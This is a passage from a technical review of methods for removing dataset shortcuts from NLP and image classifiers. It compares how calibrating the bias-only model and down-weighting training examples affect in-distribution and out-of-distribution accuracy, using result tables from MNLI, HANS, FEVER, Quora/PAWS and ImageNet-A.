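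Later comparisons of debiasing methods have not filled the gap. *DBR* (2025) proposes a new method and tests it on MNLI, HANS, FEVER and Fever-Symmetric, the datasets on which Xiong and colleagues reported their gains. Its baselines include example reweighting, product of experts and Learned-Mixin, but not MoCaD.

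## Tests on images and on newer language models

Calibrating the bias-only model made almost no difference on images. In an appendix, Xiong and colleagues repeated their comparison on nine broad classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The suspected shortcut was texture, since a network can often recognise an animal from a patch of fur or skin without using the animal's shape.

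The main model was a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. The bias-only model was a BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. Each BagNet feature depends on only a small patch of the image, so the model should pick up texture and miss most of the overall shape.

Besides ID accuracy, the evaluation included a texture-balanced score. The validation images were sorted into nine clusters by low-level colour and edge features. The score is the mean accuracy over all combinations of cluster and class with more than ten images, so rare combinations count as much as common ones. The OOD test set was ImageNet-A, which consists of natural photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies. The table gives mean percentage accuracies over five runs, with standard deviations.

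| Method | Calibration | ID | Texture-balanced | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | none | 94.6 ± 0.2 | 94.3 ± 0.3 | 31.8 ± 1.9 |
| | temperature | 94.7 ± 0.3 | 94.5 ± 0.3 | 31.9 ± 1.1 |
| | Dirichlet | 94.6 ± 0.4 | 94.3 ± 0.4 | 30.5 ± 1.2 |
| DRiFt | none | 94.6 ± 0.2 | 94.4 ± 0.3 | 31.9 ± 0.8 |
| | temperature | 94.8 ± 0.4 | 94.4 ± 0.4 | 32.5 ± 1.2 |
| | Dirichlet | 94.5 ± 0.2 | 94.3 ± 0.2 | 32.4 ± 1.0 |
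| Inverse reweighting | none | 94.5 ± 0.4 | 94.1 ± 0.5 | 31.6 ± 0.3 |
| | temperature | 94.3 ± 0.1 | 93.8 ± 0.1 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| | Dirichlet | 94.4 ± 0.4 | 94.2 ± 0.2 | 31.8 ± 0.9 |

Calibration changed ID accuracy by at most 0.2 points and the texture-balanced score by at most 0.3. The largest change on ImageNet-A was a 1.3-point fall for product of experts, which is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Xiong and colleagues point out that calibrated versions got the best debiasing scores. But they tried two calibrated versions for every uncalibrated one, so a calibrated version would score best two-thirds of the time by chance.

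Two missing numbers make the result hard to interpret. The table has no row for ordinary training, so we cannot tell whether debiasing helped or cost anything. Xiong and colleagues also give no calibration error for the BagNet, which may have been well calibrated from the start. (The ID test can at least detect a large loss, since uncalibrated Learned-Mixin scored only 90.9%.)

ImageNet-A is also an imprecise test of reliance on texture. Networks misclassify its photographs for many reasons, including distracting backgrounds, and the photographs were chosen because they fooled a network with the same architecture as the main model. In question answering, too, OOD accuracy can be a poor measure of shortcut reliance. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranked models separately by their accuracy on several datasets and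 by their reliance on five known shortcuts. The rank correlation with shortcut reliance was 0.70 for accuracy on ordinary ID data, but only 0.25 and 0.09 for two of the OOD datasets.

### Certain labels as an explanation

Xiong and colleagues suggest that people agree more easily on image classes, such as what is a bird, than on language labels, such as what a sentence entails. The signal would then be more certain for images, which would make calibration error less harmful.

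However, if the signal were that certain, debiasing would also have nothing to correct. The explanation therefore predicts that ordinary training scores as well as the three debiasing methods, and the missing row would have tested this. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with accuracies of about 32% on ImageNet-A. The threshold depends on how much of the signal the network has extracted, and the network evidently extracts little from these photographs, even if they are clear to people.

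Researchers could test the explanation directly on images that many people have labelled, by checking whether calibrating the bias-only model changes the main model's predictions mainly on the images annotators disagreed about. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because Mickus and colleagues found almost no relation between annotators' disagreement and classifiers' uncertainty on MNLI. A cleaner test would control how certain the labels are. In the ColorMNIST experiment from the theory section, the digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time, and an experimenter can change that figure. If the explanation is right, miscalibrating a colour-only model should have less effect as the figure approaches 100%.

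### Networks trained to exaggerate the shortcut

Separate work on images trains the bias-only model to rely more on the shortcut. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, used a version of Colored MNIST in which most images of a given digit share a colour. When 99% of the training images followed this pattern, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on images whose colours were unrelated to the digits, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased images. The same pattern did not lower accuracy when the task was to name the colour. They concluded that a shortcut hurts only if it is easier to learn than the signal. The network learned the images that fit such a shortcut before the others.

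Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side, and both see the whole image. The first, the biased network, takes the place of the bias-only model. Its loss is generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − p^g) / g,

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and g is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^g. At g = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while an example with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. The biased network therefore concentrates on examples it already finds easy, and images that contradict the shortcut have little influence on it.

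The second network is the main model, and each of its training examples gets the weight

W = L_B / (L_B + L_M),

where L_B and L_M are the ordinary cross-entropy losses of the biased network and the main model on that example. Suppose the main model gives the correct label 0.6. If the biased network gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.09. If the biased network gives it 0.05, the weight is 0.85. Images that the shortcut gets wrong thus count about nine times as much.

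Generalised cross-entropy makes a network over-confident even when the network minimises it perfectly. If the true label probabilities are b(y), the expected loss is lowest when the network's probabilities are proportional to b(y)^(1/(1 − g)), which is the same as applying a temperature of 1 − g to calibrated probabilities. At g = 0.7 the temperature is 0.3, and with two labels the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to a label whose true probability is 0.8.

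The threshold rule does not carry over directly to the biased network used by Nam and colleagues. Under the rule, a bias-only probability of 0.99 where 0.8 is correct should do serious damage. But the rule compares the bias-only probability with the label's true probability given the shortcut alone, whereas the biased network sees the whole image and could learn the signal too. Exaggerating the network's early predictions helps to prevent that, so Nam and colleagues accept distorted probabilities to keep the network relying on the shortcut.

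The weights also lead to a different optimum than inverse reweighting does. Suppose the biased network stays fixed at a probability q for one of two labels, and the main model trains until the weighted gradients cancel, with the weights treated as constants at each step. The main model then predicts that label when the label's true probability given the whole image exceeds 0.74 for q = 0.8, or 0.92 for q = 0.95. With inverse reweighting, these thresholds would be 0.8 and 0.95. A perfectly calibrated biased network would therefore correct slightly too little, and mild over-confidence would be better. In practice, both networks keep changing during training, so the threshold changes too.

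The rule applies more closely to a successor, *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient* (Ahn, Kim and Yun, 2022), which first trains a biased network with generalised cross-entropy at g = 0.7. It then samples each example in proportion to the size of its gradient in the network's last layer. With two labels, this size is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct label, times a factor that does not depend on the label. This is the 1 − b(y) weighting from the first section, so the threshold is again the biased network's probability, which is deliberately extreme. This should do little harm on images of digits, where the shape almost determines the label, but it would be risky on sentence pairs whose labels are disputed.

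### What the exaggerated shortcut gains and costs

Ahn and colleagues compared their method, PGD, with ordinary training, Learning from Failure, JTT and Disen. JTT selects examples by whether a first network classifies them correctly, and Disen also augments the network's internal features. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over three runs on test sets meant to be free of the shortcut. Multi-bias MNIST has seven simultaneous shortcuts, Corrupted CIFAR pairs objects with image distortions such as frost, and BFFHQ pairs gender with age in face photographs.

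| Dataset | Training images against the shortcut | Ordinary | Learning from Failure | JTT | Disen | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 60.9 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 94.6 | 96.9 |
| | 5% | 95.1 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Multi-bias MNIST | 10% per shortcut | 25.2 | 19.2 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 61.4 |
| | 30% per shortcut | 87.6 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 88.4 | 90.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR | 0.5% | 23.1 | 28.8 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 30.2 |
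| | 5% | 39.3 | 50.2 | 45.1 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 77.8 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 84.2 |

Learning from Failure beats ordinary training in six of the seven rows, often by a wide margin. On Multi-bias MNIST, however, it scores 6 points below ordinary training, while PGD, which uses the same exaggerating loss, scores 36 points above. How a method turns the biased network's output into weights must matter a good deal, although the two methods also differ in whether they train the networks in sequence or together. Absolute scores are not comparable between studies. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% of images going against the shortcut, Learning from Failure scored 91.4% here and 63.4% in Nam and colleagues' own experiments, and the scores for ordinary training differed by almost as much.

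Neither study's main tables give ID accuracy, but we can calculate it from Nam and colleagues' figures. Their unbiased test set contains every combination of digit and colour equally often, so a tenth of it follows the shortcut. They report accuracy on the whole set and on the other nine tenths, so we can work out accuracy on the shortcut-following tenth by subtraction, provided both figures come from the same runs.

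| Training images that follow the shortcut | Ordinary: test images with / against the shortcut | Learning from Failure: with / against |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8 / 75.2 | 82.0 / 85.8 |
| 98% | 99.7 / 58.1 | 78.8 / 80.7 |
| 99% | 99.9 / 44.8 | 72.4 / 74.2 |
| 99.5% | 100 / 28.2 | 62.5 / 63.5 |

On data with the same mix as the 95% training set, ordinary training would score about 98.5% and Learning from Failure about 82%. This ID loss of 16 points is much larger than any in the language experiments. Most of it was avoidable, since Group DRO, which needs a colour label for every training image, did almost as well on the unbiased set (84.5%, against 85.4% for Learning from Failure) and, by the same calculation, its ID accuracy would be about 96%. The difference in ID accuracy between the two methods could be explained by over-correction, or by the small weight that Learning from Failure leaves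 on 95% of the training images.

Later work amplifies the bias further. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) trains several networks briefly and uses them to select training data in which the shortcut is even stronger. Generalised cross-entropy gave better debiasing than ordinary cross-entropy in this paper, so sharper separation mattered more than accurate probabilities for selecting examples. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) generates synthetic images that follow the shortcut and uses them to train a "bias amplifier". Its benchmarks include a nine-class version of ImageNet and ImageNet-A, so they would also suit a fuller test of calibration.

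### Current language models on HANS

The debiasing experiments on language used BERT, but much larger models have now been tested on the same sentence pairs. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) measured the accuracy and confidence on HANS of five "decision models", which return a probability for each answer option in one pass instead of generating text. All five were built on the Qwen3.5 language model, and they answered up to 300 HANS pairs, half of them entailments. For comparison, Delaunay tested Gemma4-8B, a general language model, first by reading the probabilities of its first output token and then by asking it to write its probabilities out.

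| Model | Parameters | HANS accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 66.3% | 0.213 | 0.042 |
| Tev1-4B | 4 billion | 93.3% | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Nimble-9B | 9 billion | 89.3% | 0.087 | 0.034 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 9 billion | 92.3% | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| Clef-27B | 27 billion | 94.0% | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Gemma4-8B, first token | 8 billion | 81.0% | 0.144 | 0.048 |
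| Gemma4-8B, written probabilities | 8 billion | 54.0% | 0.378 | 0.168 |

The smallest model had a mean confidence of 87.6% on HANS, 21.3 points above its accuracy. Its ECE equals this difference, so no bin was noticeably under-confident. On ordinary inference pairs, the same model was 86.3% accurate with a mean confidence of 84.8%. Its errors on HANS were mostly on non-entailments in which the hypothesis consists of consecutive words or a grammatical unit from the premise, as expected if the model relies on the overlap shortcut.

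This over-confidence appears in a complete model after the data have changed, so it is not evidence that a bias-only model is miscalibrated. In the MNLI counts from the first section, 89% of the pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise are entailments. A bias-only model that assigns every such pair a 0.89 probability of entailment is calibrated on MNLI and would be the right one for debiasing. On HANS, where half the pairs are entailments, the same model would be right 50% of the time and look over-confident by 39 points.

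The remedy also differs, because a bias-only model has to be calibrated on data like the training data, where the shortcut works. Delaunay fitted the temperatures on HANS itself and tested each on pairs left out of the fit. Doing the same to the bias-only model would lower its confidence from 0.89 towards 0.5 and remove the correction that debiasing needs.

The larger decision models mostly avoid the overlap shortcut even though the experiment included no debiasing step, but HANS has been public since 2019 and their training data may have included similar examples. However, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in training text cause language models to make consistent, high-confidence errors that persist as models grow and that confidence-based detectors miss.

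### Debiasing of newer models and reward models

Two literature searches, one on large language models and one on reward models, found no study that calibrates a bias-only model before using it to train the main model. The searches were too brief to establish that no such study exists.

Product of experts is still used, but on small models. *UNMASK* (2026) applies it to BERT and reports HANS accuracy of 63.8%, compared with 52.4% for ordinary training. Its results by category help show which half of HANS improves, a question the 2021 experiments left open. Average accuracy on non-entailments rose from about 5% to 33%. The overall score implies that accuracy on entailments fell from about 99% to 95%, although the paper's text reports more than 97%. Either way, this uncalibrated version wrongly rejected few true entailments, so over-correction was at most a small problem on these pairs. The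 study does not report the model's confidence.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, recommends a well-calibrated bias-only model but does not compare it with a badly calibrated one. In the experiment, which used ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters), ID accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%. Despite the title, the method is a form of reweighting that divides each example's loss by a power of the bias-only model's highest probability, regardless of which label is correct. Every label of a given input then gets the same weight, so the best possible main model is still the ordinary classifier, and calibration could not move its threshold. The small drop in ID accuracy is therefore not evidence about product of experts.

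Reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them, have well-known shortcuts, such as giving longer answers higher scores. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) comes closest to using a bias-only model. It trains a second model to predict the reward from length, then trains the reward model to keep its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. Multiplying the prediction by a constant leaves the correlation unchanged, so the kind of over-confidence that temperature scaling corrects would make no difference.

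*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses "calibration" in another sense. It estimates how much of the reward gap between two answers comes from a feature such as length, and subtracts that amount after training. In many reward models, the gap represents the log-odds that people prefer the first answer. The subtraction is then equivalent to dividing by a bias-only model's odds, and an estimate twice the correct size would act like a temperature of 0.5. The threshold argument should therefore apply almost unchanged, so this method would be a good way to test it.

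*One Bias After Another* (2026) studies reward models' preference for confidently worded answers, whether or not they are correct. It corrects the models' internal representations with probes, which are simple classifiers that read those representations, and needs no bias-only model. The paper uses "calibration" to mean the rank correlation between reward and correctness, which was at most 0.35 before the correction. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant would not change this correlation, so it doesn't measure whether probabilities are too extreme.

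## Experiments on a second cause: training examples that lose their weight

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues attributed the loss of ID accuracy to a shortage of training signal. Product of experts shrinks the gradient on examples that the bias-only model already solves, so the main model learns little from them and in effect trains on less data. In a model debiased with overlap features on MNLI, they found that the drop in ID accuracy came largely from examples that the bias-only model solves. The threshold effect would produce the same pattern, because an over-confident bias-only model causes false reversals mainly where it is confident and right. Separating the two causes therefore requires other evidence.

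### The gradient on one example

For a single example, the product-of-experts loss raises the main model's logit for the correct label with a gradient of magnitude 1 − r, where r is the probability that the combined model gives to that label. In ordinary training the magnitude is 1 − m, where m is the main model's own probability for the label.

Suppose there are two labels and the main model so far gives each a probability of 0.5. In ordinary training the force is 0.5. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.8, the combined probability is also 0.8 and the force drops to 0.2. If the bias-only model gives it 0.99, the force is 0.01. Raising the bias-only probability from 0.8 to 0.99 therefore makes the example count one-twentieth as much.

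He and colleagues derived the general result for DRiFt. The gradient on an example approaches zero as the bias-only model's probability for the correct label approaches 1. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

### Lost data and a moved threshold

Applying the same arithmetic to a group of examples shows how the two causes differ. Suppose 100 training pairs have high overlap, 80 are entailments and 20 are not, and the main model still gives each label a probability of 0.5.

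| Bias-only probability of entailment | Force per entailment | Force per non-entailment | Total towards entailment | Total towards non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no correction) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.8 (calibrated) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.99 (over-confident) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 19.8 |

At 0.8 the two totals are equal, so high overlap by itself no longer pushes the main model towards either label. At 0.99 the push towards non-entailment is about 25 times stronger than the push towards entailment, which is the threshold effect as it appears during training. The sum of the two totals also falls, from 50 to 32 to 20.6.

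The shrinking sum exaggerates the loss of data because He and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its steps to the typical size of the gradient. Shrinking every gradient equally would therefore change little. Unequal weights do more harm, which survey statisticians measure by the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each example. Inverse reweighting has the same optimum as product of experts, and its weights are easy to calculate. With a bias-only probability of 0.8, the 80 entailments get a weight of 1.25 and the 20 non-entailments a weight of 5, so the effective sample size is 64. With 0.99, the weights are 1.01 and 100, and the effective sample size is 22, hardly more than the 20 counterexamples alone.

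Even a calibrated correction therefore effectively removes about a third of the data at this level of overlap, and over-confidence raises this loss to almost four fifths. The threshold effect is a property of the optimum, so it would remain with unlimited data. Lost weight only makes the optimum harder to reach, so its effect should fade with more data or longer training. Lost weight can also hurt OOD accuracy, because high-overlap entailments still contain information about how meaning relates to the label.

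He et al. found that their models converged slowly under DRiFt, and trained BERT for eight epochs instead of the four they used for ordinary training. BERT still lost almost three points on MNLI with hand-crafted features, so slow learning alone is unlikely to explain the loss.

They also tried a baseline that deletes every training example the bias-only model gets right. It lost a lot of ID accuracy, which they attributed to the smaller training set. But deletion also shifts the threshold as far as possible. Of the 100 pairs above, only the 20 non-entailments would remain, and the main model would learn that high overlap means non-entailment. Deleting the same number of examples at random would have been a fairer test of the effect of losing data.

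### Confidence regularization

Utama and colleagues' remedy, confidence regularization, uses the bias-only model to soften the training targets instead of shrinking the gradients. They first train a "teacher", an ordinary BERT, on the dataset. For each training example, let t(j) be the teacher's probability for label j, and let β be the bias-only model's probability for the true label. The new target is

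target(j) = t(j)^(1 − β) / Σₖ t(k)^(1 − β).

A second BERT, the main model, then learns to match these targets.

If the teacher assigns the three labels probabilities of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and β is 0.8, the target is about (0.47, 0.26, 0.26). If β is 0.95, the target is about (0.37, 0.32, 0.32). At β = 0, the teacher's probabilities are unchanged. The formula is temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each example, 1/(1 − β), which is 5 in the first case and 20 in the second. An over-confident bias-only model makes the targets flatter than they should be, but the teacher's top label always keeps the highest probability.

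The teacher gives each input fixed probabilities, and every possible β preserves their order, so the average target for that input has the same top label as the teacher's output. A main model that matched its targets perfectly would therefore give the teacher's labels everywhere, neither losing ID accuracy nor gaining OOD accuracy. Any gain on HANS must come from a real network's imperfect fit, presumably because softened targets reward it less for relying on overlap.

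### Results on MNLI and FEVER

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs except on MNLI-hard. MNLI-hard is a test set of the same kind as Hard-CD.

| Bias-only model | Test set | Ordinary BERT | Product of experts | Learned-Mixin | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap features | MNLI (ID) | 84.3 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| | HANS (OOD) | 61.1 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
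| Hypothesis-only | MNLI (ID) | 84.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| | MNLI-hard (OOD) | 76.8 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| Claim-only | FEVER (ID) | 85.8 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 86.4 |
| | Fever-Symmetric v1 (OOD) | 57.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| | Fever-Symmetric v2 (OOD) | 64.4 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 66.2 |

With the overlap features, confidence regularization matched product of experts on HANS and lost no ID accuracy. With the hypothesis-only model, it gained half as much as product of experts on MNLI-hard. As with Hard-CD, the smaller gain is hard to interpret because an excessive correction can score well.

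Confidence regularization avoids both suspected causes of the accuracy loss under product of experts, since no target reverses a label and every example keeps a target to learn from. Its success on MNLI therefore does not show why the loss occurred.

About 3.3 of the 8 points gained on HANS did not come from correcting for the shortcut. When Utama and colleagues trained the main model on the teacher's unscaled probabilities, without any bias-only model, it scored 84.6% on MNLI and 64.4% on HANS.

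They also reported results for the HANS non-entailments whose hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. BERT got 5.6% of them right, product of experts 36.0% and confidence regularization 43.0%. Averaged over both labels, accuracy on this type of pair was 52.7%, 65.3% and 66.5%. If the two sets of figures come from comparable runs, accuracy on the entailments was about 100%, 95% and 90%. Confidence regularization thus rejected more true entailments than product of experts did, even though its targets cannot reverse a label, so a few wrongly rejected entailments are poor evidence of a misplaced threshold.

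### Calibration of the main models

Utama and colleagues also measured the ECE of the main models. On MNLI it was 9.0% for ordinary BERT, 7.7% for product of experts, 9.9% for Learned-Mixin and 5.4% for confidence regularization. On MNLI's second development set, which comes from different kinds of text, the values were 8.5%, 7.6%, 9.5% and 5.6%.

A low ECE on ID data is a questionable goal for a debiased model. In the worked example from the theory section, one kind of input is 70% likely to be an entailment based on its meaning alone, and 90% likely based on meaning and overlap together. A perfectly debiased model assigns it a probability of 0.7 but is right 90% of the time on ID data, so it looks under-confident there. If ordinary BERT is over-confident, any method that lowers its confidence, as softened targets do by design, will at first improve its ECE, whether or not the method removes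 the shortcut. The ECE figures are therefore little evidence for or against either cause of the ID loss.

ECE also does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, studied this in classifiers debiased for gender or ethnicity without bias-only models. They scored each classifier by its average error as it declined to answer more and more of the cases it was least sure of. On a set of biographies, one resampling method cut accuracy by only 0.9% in relative terms but made this score more than 25% worse, so accuracy alone can miss much of the harm that debiasing does to confidence.

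### Quora question pairs, where the shortcut solves most of the data

Overlap is a much stronger shortcut in the Quora dataset of question pairs than in MNLI. Utama and colleagues found that overlap features alone are enough to classify almost 80% of the Quora training pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Their bias-only model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of Quora examples and 12% of MNLI examples.

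The OOD test set was PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), whose question pairs share most of their words but usually differ in meaning, such as a question about flying from Paris to Rome and one about flying from Rome to Paris. The table gives accuracy in percent for each label.

| Test pairs | Ordinary BERT | Product of experts | Learned-Mixin | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
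| Quora, duplicates (ID) | 88.4 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| Quora, non-duplicates (ID) | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 91.5 |
| PAWS, duplicates (OOD) | 96.9 | 71.0 | 69.7 | 91.0 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates (OOD) | 9.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 19.8 |

On the Quora pairs, product of experts lost 7.6 points on duplicates and gained 1.0 on non-duplicates. A shortage of training data should not improve results on either label, so at least part of this change looks like a shift in the threshold towards "not a duplicate".

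Confidence regularization lowered accuracy on both labels, by 3.4 points on duplicates and 1.0 on non-duplicates, and both drops are several times their standard errors. A shift in the ideal threshold cannot explain them, because the targets preserve the teacher's top label. Utama and colleagues' explanation, that the main model has little to learn from targets close to even odds, is more plausible. With two labels, a teacher probability of 0.9 becomes 0.61 at β = 0.8 and 0.53 at β = 0.95, so more than half of the targets are close to even odds. This result is the best evidence in these experiments that a weak training signal can lower ID accuracy by itself.

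Duplicates make up about 37% of the Quora development pairs. Overall accuracy therefore fell from 91.0% to about 88.8% with product of experts and to 89.1% with confidence regularization, a much smaller difference than the figures for duplicates suggest.

On PAWS, product of experts classified far more non-duplicates correctly than ordinary BERT, but it also rejected 29% of the true paraphrases, compared with 3% for BERT. Averaged over the two labels, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 60.5% with product of experts and to 55.4% with confidence regularization. The rejected paraphrases could indicate over-correction. But a very confident bias-only model is not necessarily over-confident, and if it is right almost 80% of the time, many of its high probabilities may be justified. Without knowing the bias-only model's calibration error, we cannot tell from the Quora results how much of the damage better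 calibration would prevent.

Utama and colleagues also added up to 2,500 PAWS pairs to the Quora training set of about 364,000. With all 2,500 added, ordinary BERT scored 71.63% on the remaining PAWS pairs and confidence regularization scored 77.05%. Product of experts reached 93% on non-duplicates, but its accuracy on duplicates fell sharply. The gradient rule predicts this shift, because the added non-duplicates contradict the shortcut and each carries many times the weight of a duplicate that the bias-only model already solves.

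### Which words the two models rely on

Down-weighting an example is wasteful if the main model would have learned something useful from it. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don’t Discard All the Biased Instances*, estimated how often this might happen. They trained an ordinary BERT as the main model on MNLI and on FEVER. For each dataset they also trained two bias-only models: a BERT given only the hypothesis or claim, and a TinyBERT given the whole input. They looked at the "easy" examples, which both the main model and the bias-only model classify correctly.

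Their method removes one word (or word fragment) at a time and records how much the logit of the true label falls, which gives each model a list of numbers, one per word. If the two lists have a high cosine similarity, the models rely on the same words. To choose a cut-off, two annotators compared the lists for 250 examples in each of the four settings and judged whether the models had used similar evidence. The cut-off reproduced their judgements of dissimilar pairs with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 90.9 and 94.5.

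| Dataset | Bias-only model | Easy examples (share of the validation set) | Easy examples on which the models relied on different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Hypothesis-only | 5,381 (54.8%) | 32.0% |
| | TinyBERT | 6,090 (62.0%) | 32.4% |
| FEVER | Claim-only | 12,627 (63.1%) | 30.0% |
| | TinyBERT | 13,328 (66.6%) | 49.5% |

In one MNLI pair, the hypothesis-only model predicted "contradiction" mostly from the word "never". The main model also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. On FEVER, and on MNLI with the hypothesis-only model, such differences between the models' cues were most common when the first text supported the second. When the texts contradicted each other, the main model mostly used the same cues as the bias-only model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore suggest down-weighting examples less for some labels, such as "supports" in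 FEVER.

They conclude that down-weighting all of these examples wastes training data, and they warn that a main model that uses different words may be using another shortcut. In their validation, the annotators judged the lists of numbers, so their agreement shows that the cosine summarizes those lists well, but not whether removing words one at a time reveals what a model relies on. The comparisons with the hypothesis-only and claim-only models also left out the words of the premise or evidence, so they may miss cases where the main model used those words.

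The waste is also harder to avoid than the percentages suggest. In the group of 100 pairs above, the entailments must lose weight for the two totals to balance, even if the main model interprets some of them perfectly. Restoring those to full weight would make the entailment total larger again. Amirkhani and Pilehvar did not retrain a main model with different weights, so their study does not measure how much the lost weight reduced ID accuracy. *Guide the Learner* (2023) builds on their finding by making the product-of-experts loss depend on the similarity of the two models' word attributions as well as their predictions.

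### Keeping every example at full weight

Divergence-Based Regularization, the method in *DBR*, keeps the ordinary loss on every example and adds a penalty. A normally trained BERT first identifies the three words in each pair that contribute most to the true label. The main model then processes the pair with and without these words, and the penalty grows with the distance between its two predictions. Always hiding the words ("hard masking") can destroy a sentence's meaning. "Soft masking" hides them with a probability set by a bias-only model, which receives only the three words. The more extreme this model's predictions are, the higher the probability.

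| Test set | Ordinary BERT | Soft masking | Hard masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, second development set (ID) | 84.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
| HANS (OOD) | 62.4 | 68.6 | 67.4 |
| MNLI-hard (OOD) | 77.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| FEVER (ID) | 85.6 | 86.4 | 85.4 |
| Fever-Symmetric v1 (OOD) | 55.1 | 59.2 | 55.1 |
| Fever-Symmetric v2 (OOD) | 63.1 | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| Quora (ID) | 91.0 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| PAWS (OOD) | 33.5 | 41.8 | 41.2 |

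Soft masking raised every OOD score and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The table in *DBR* has no standard deviations. The paper copies several rival methods' scores from earlier work, so the comparison with its own BERT is the most reliable. As with confidence regularization, the result fits both explanations of the drop in ID accuracy, because no label loses weight and the training loss never divides by a bias-only probability.

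The bias-only model in this method reached 97.25% accuracy on MNLI from three words per pair, while the hand-crafted features of He and colleagues reached 65.4%. A BERT trained on the same examples had chosen the words for their contribution to the true label, so the selection, or the way BERT encoded the words, probably revealed the label. If so, the bias-only model's confidence is a doubtful measure of how much a pair depends on a shortcut. The damage is limited because the method uses that confidence only to determine how often to remove the words.

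The Quora results also suggest that the trade-off is partly unavoidable. Overlap is enough to classify almost 80% of the data correctly, so any classifier that ignores it must give up some ID accuracy. In the same table, Learned-Mixin scores 86.6% on the Quora pairs and 56.8% on PAWS. Soft masking gives up very little ID accuracy, scoring 90.7% on the Quora pairs, but it scores only 41.8% on PAWS.

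### Down-weighting with the threshold held still

Two experiments come close to isolating the effect of lost weight. In one ablation, Utama and colleagues trained BERT on the ordinary labels but weighted each example by the softened target for its true label. If the teacher is right about an example, this weight is between one third and 1, so a strong shortcut can reduce it by at most a factor of three. With two labels, this weighting cannot change the best label for an input, and with three labels it can do so only when the top two are close. The model scored 84.7% on MNLI and 65.3% on HANS, both above ordinary BERT. Mild down-weighting therefore did not reduce ID accuracy when the threshold barely changed.

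Mathew's reweighting, which cannot move the threshold, gives a similar result, but the data are less reliable. It raises the bias-only model's highest probability to the power −1.5, so with three labels the weights can differ by at most a factor of 5.2. ID accuracy drops by 0.2 points, or about 20 of 9,824 test pairs, which is within sampling error. The data are less reliable because the paper gives two different accuracies for its hypothesis-only model (57.7% and 45.8%), its comparison of different powers is a simulation, and its two example weights, 0.3 and 2.8, differ by more than the formula allows.

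The Quora and MNLI results differ as expected if losing training data lowers ID accuracy. Confidence regularization lost about two points of ID accuracy on Quora, where the bias-only model solved 53% of examples with high confidence, and none on MNLI, where the share was 12%. Removing that 12% entirely would still leave about 346,000 MNLI training pairs, so a smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the 1.5 points that product of experts lost there. This argument is not conclusive, because examples with lower bias-only probabilities also lose some weight and the lost pairs are of one kind rather than a random sample. But it agrees with Xiong and colleagues' finding that calibrating the overlap model recovers most of its ID loss.

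With the shallow BERT, more than half of the ID loss remained after calibration, and training examples losing weight may explain the rest. To test this, researchers could weight examples as Mathew did but much more steeply, using the shallow model's confidence. If ID accuracy then fell by two points with the threshold fixed, lost weight would be enough to explain the remaining loss. For the opposite test, they could train BERT normally and then subtract the shallow model's log-probabilities from BERT's outputs. This would move the threshold without reducing the weight of any training example.

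## Experiments that limit or restore the bias-only model's influence

Product of experts applies the bias-only model's probabilities at full strength to every training example, then discards that model at test time. Some methods instead let the main model rescale this correction during training, or weaken it by mixing in the ordinary loss. Others restore the bias-only model's influence at test time. Each change moves the decision threshold, so the threshold rule helps predict when that change should work.

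### A learned gate

Clark and colleagues designed Learned-Mixin for shortcuts whose reliability varies from input to input. During training, the combined prediction is

softmax(log m + g(x) · log b),

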